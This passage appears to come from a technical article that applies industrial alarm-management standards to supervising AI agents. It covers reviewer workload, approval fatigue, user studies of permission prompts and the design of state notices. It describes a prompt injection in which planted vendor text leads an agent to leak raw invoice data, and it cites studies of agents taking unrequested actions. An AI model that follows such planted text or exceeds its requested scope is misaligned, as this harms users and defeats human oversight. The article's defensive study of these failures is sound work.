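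IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that an *alarm* in this sense indicates a problem that requires an operator to act. A rate limit that doesn't threaten the deadline therefore shouldn't raise one. During the four-hour outage described earlier, the e-mail service's circuit breaker would open more than 370 times as its trial messages failed. If every opening raised an alarm, the operator would get more than 370 alarms for one fault. Plant engineers call an alarm that repeats like this a *chattering* alarm.

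The definitions in the middle column come from the IChemE Safety Centre and from two pages of the OPC Foundation's standard for industrial communication, *4.8 Alarms* and *5.8 Alarm model*.

| Alarm state | In a plant | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | An operator has seen the alarm. The sound stops, but the light stays on until the problem is gone. | The operator has seen the write-off request, which still needs an answer. |
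| Latched | The alarm stays active until someone resets it, even if the reading returns to normal. | A suspected hijack stays on the display although the agent's output looks normal again. |
| Shelved | An operator hides a nuisance alarm for a limited time. | The operator hides the mail outage for an hour while the provider repairs it. |
| Suppressed by the system | The system hides an alarm that means nothing in the plant's present state. | The "behind schedule" alarm is off during a trial run. |
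| Out of service | Maintenance staff hide the alarm of equipment they are working on. | Engineers hide the alarm of an error monitor they are replacing. |

A shelved, suppressed or out-of-service alarm still works in the background, unlike a disabled one. If a system can't determine after a restart whether it had suppressed an alarm, the OPC Foundation requires it to treat the alarm as not suppressed. The same rule would suit an agent dashboard, because an unnecessary alarm does less harm than a missing one.

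Agent dashboards often handle acknowledgement badly. If clicking "seen" removes a write-off request from the list, the next shift won't know that the run is still waiting. Shelving, which hides a request for a set time, also needs a limit that depends on the run. An operator shouldn't be able to hide a request until 7 a.m. if leaving it unanswered means customers will pay twice at 6 a.m.

Plant engineers call an alarm "stale" when it has been active for a long time, such as 24 hours. In ASP, "stale" means a value may be out of date. A company that uses both meanings should choose a different word for one of them.

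### How many requests one operator can handle

IChemE Safety Centre gives these limits for each operator's console, based on the two standards and on EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
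| Alarms active for a long time | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An *alarm flood* starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The target is one alarm per ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. In an example table hosted by the automation supplier Emerson, one or two alarms per ten minutes are acceptable, and action is needed only above three. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that operators may manage ten in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple.

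Suppose each agent in a fleet asks for approval three times during an eight-hour night. At the target rate of one request every ten minutes, one operator can answer 48 requests a night, enough for 16 agents. A fleet of 200 agents would send 600 requests, or 12.5 every ten minutes. One operator would face a flood all night, and the company would need 13 operators to meet the target.

These limits are only a starting point, because approving a payment differs from correcting a fault in a plant. An operator may decide on a payment in half a minute and doesn't have to monitor equipment afterwards. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures. But the limits do show that reviewers can be overloaded even when they keep up with the queue. The twelve reviewers in the earlier example handle 200 requests an hour, so each gets almost three every ten minutes, which counts as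 poor under these limits.

Too many requests can also reduce safety, because a tired reviewer may approve a malicious one without reading it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions for review can therefore be less safe than sending fewer. The right number depends on the reviewer and the work.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual's draft rather than a standard, proposes detecting such fatigue. In an invented example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the approver's decision time falls from 45 seconds to under 3. The system then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. A short decision time is a useful warning sign, but it can mean the requests are easy. The forced break leaves agents waiting, so the company needs a second approver or a safe default for that half hour.

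### Experiments on permission prompts

Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers showed that people are poor at catching dangerous requests among routine ones. Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 examined whether a better display or better timing helps.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request is dangerous only because of the raw rows copied into the file several steps earlier.

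They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact settings of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
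| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version showed reviewers, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The further gain from organizing them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Neither the log nor the summary worked well for requests whose danger depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a manager who sees one bad request a month.

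A summary of consequences also has to be correct. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the program that would produce the summary detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The summary would not warn reviewers about most of the violations the program missed.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved every action individually. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participants. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading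 private data.

The rules gave less protection. People in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved everything individually and 46.1% in the group with the model. They reported feeling just as much in control. The study doesn't establish why they approved more. Some people may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of the group without rules or a model approved an unrequested call to the airport. Yan also assigned all later recruits to the rules group, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

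For the billing agent, the rule "never above €200, otherwise allow" would decide most refund cases in advance, while "ask me about refunds" decides very few. The prompt for any remaining case should show the original instruction beside the action, so that the manager can see whether anyone requested it. Software practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

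Faults in finished work can be hard to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found the fault when a check visibly failed, but often missed it and remained highly confident when all the checks passed. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. An operator who sees 6,000 accounts marked "completed" is in much the same position. A dashboard could help by showing a few old and new balances side by side, so that the operator has more than a green label to check.

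In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. The migration could stop for a check after the first hundred accounts, when a mistake in copying balances would still be easy to correct.

### What a state notice should contain

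When a run halts or loses a protection, the operator needs a short notice with everything required for the next decision:

- the state, and whether it is ordered or confirmed
- the cause, and who or what set the state
- the time the run entered it
- the side effects that are complete and those whose outcome is uncertain
- who may end the state
- what happens at the deadline if nobody acts

The notice below is for the billing migration at 3:05 a.m., five minutes after the operator on call paused it.

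| Field | Notice |
|---|---|
| Run | Billing migration, 10,000 accounts, due by 06:00 |
| State | **Paused, confirmed.** The runtime reported the halt at 03:00:14. The gateway has seen no calls since 03:00:03. |
| Cause | The operator on call ordered the pause after a customer reported a wrong balance. |
| Entered | Ordered 03:00:04, halted 03:00:14 |
| Also in force | Degraded and restricted since 02:40. Smaller model in use, no write-offs allowed. Automatic balance check off, audit log working. |
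| Done | 6,201 accounts moved and customers e-mailed. 12 disputed accounts held for a decision. |
| Uncertain | Account 6,214. The new account is live. The agent sent the request to close the old one at 03:00:03 and got no reply. |
| Who may end it | The operator who ordered the pause. If they are unavailable, the shift lead, after checking the complaint. |
| Needed before resuming | Check whether the old account 6,214 is closed. Find out whether other balances are wrong. |
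| Deadline | At 06:00 both systems charge their customers and the change window closes. If account 6,214 is still unsettled at 05:30, the runtime alerts the billing clerk on duty. The run stays paused, and after 06:00 it also needs a new change window. |
| Cost of waiting | About 208 more accounts left unmoved at 06:00 for every ten minutes |

The runtime should fill in this notice from its own records and the gateway's, not from the agent's account. Holloran similarly recommends that ordinary code calculate the effect shown on approval screens, because a hijacked model can write a convincing explanation for a harmful action. A reviewer who sees "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" will notice the error at once, but may miss it if the screen instead shows a sentence about processing the customer's refund.

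ASP can supply only part of the notice. Its events include the new state, the time, the source and a short reason, but they must not contain sensitive data such as customer details. The dashboard therefore has to get the side effects from the runtime's records, and only for people allowed to see them. The draft has no standard field for who may end a state or what happens at the deadline, so each company would have to add those itself.
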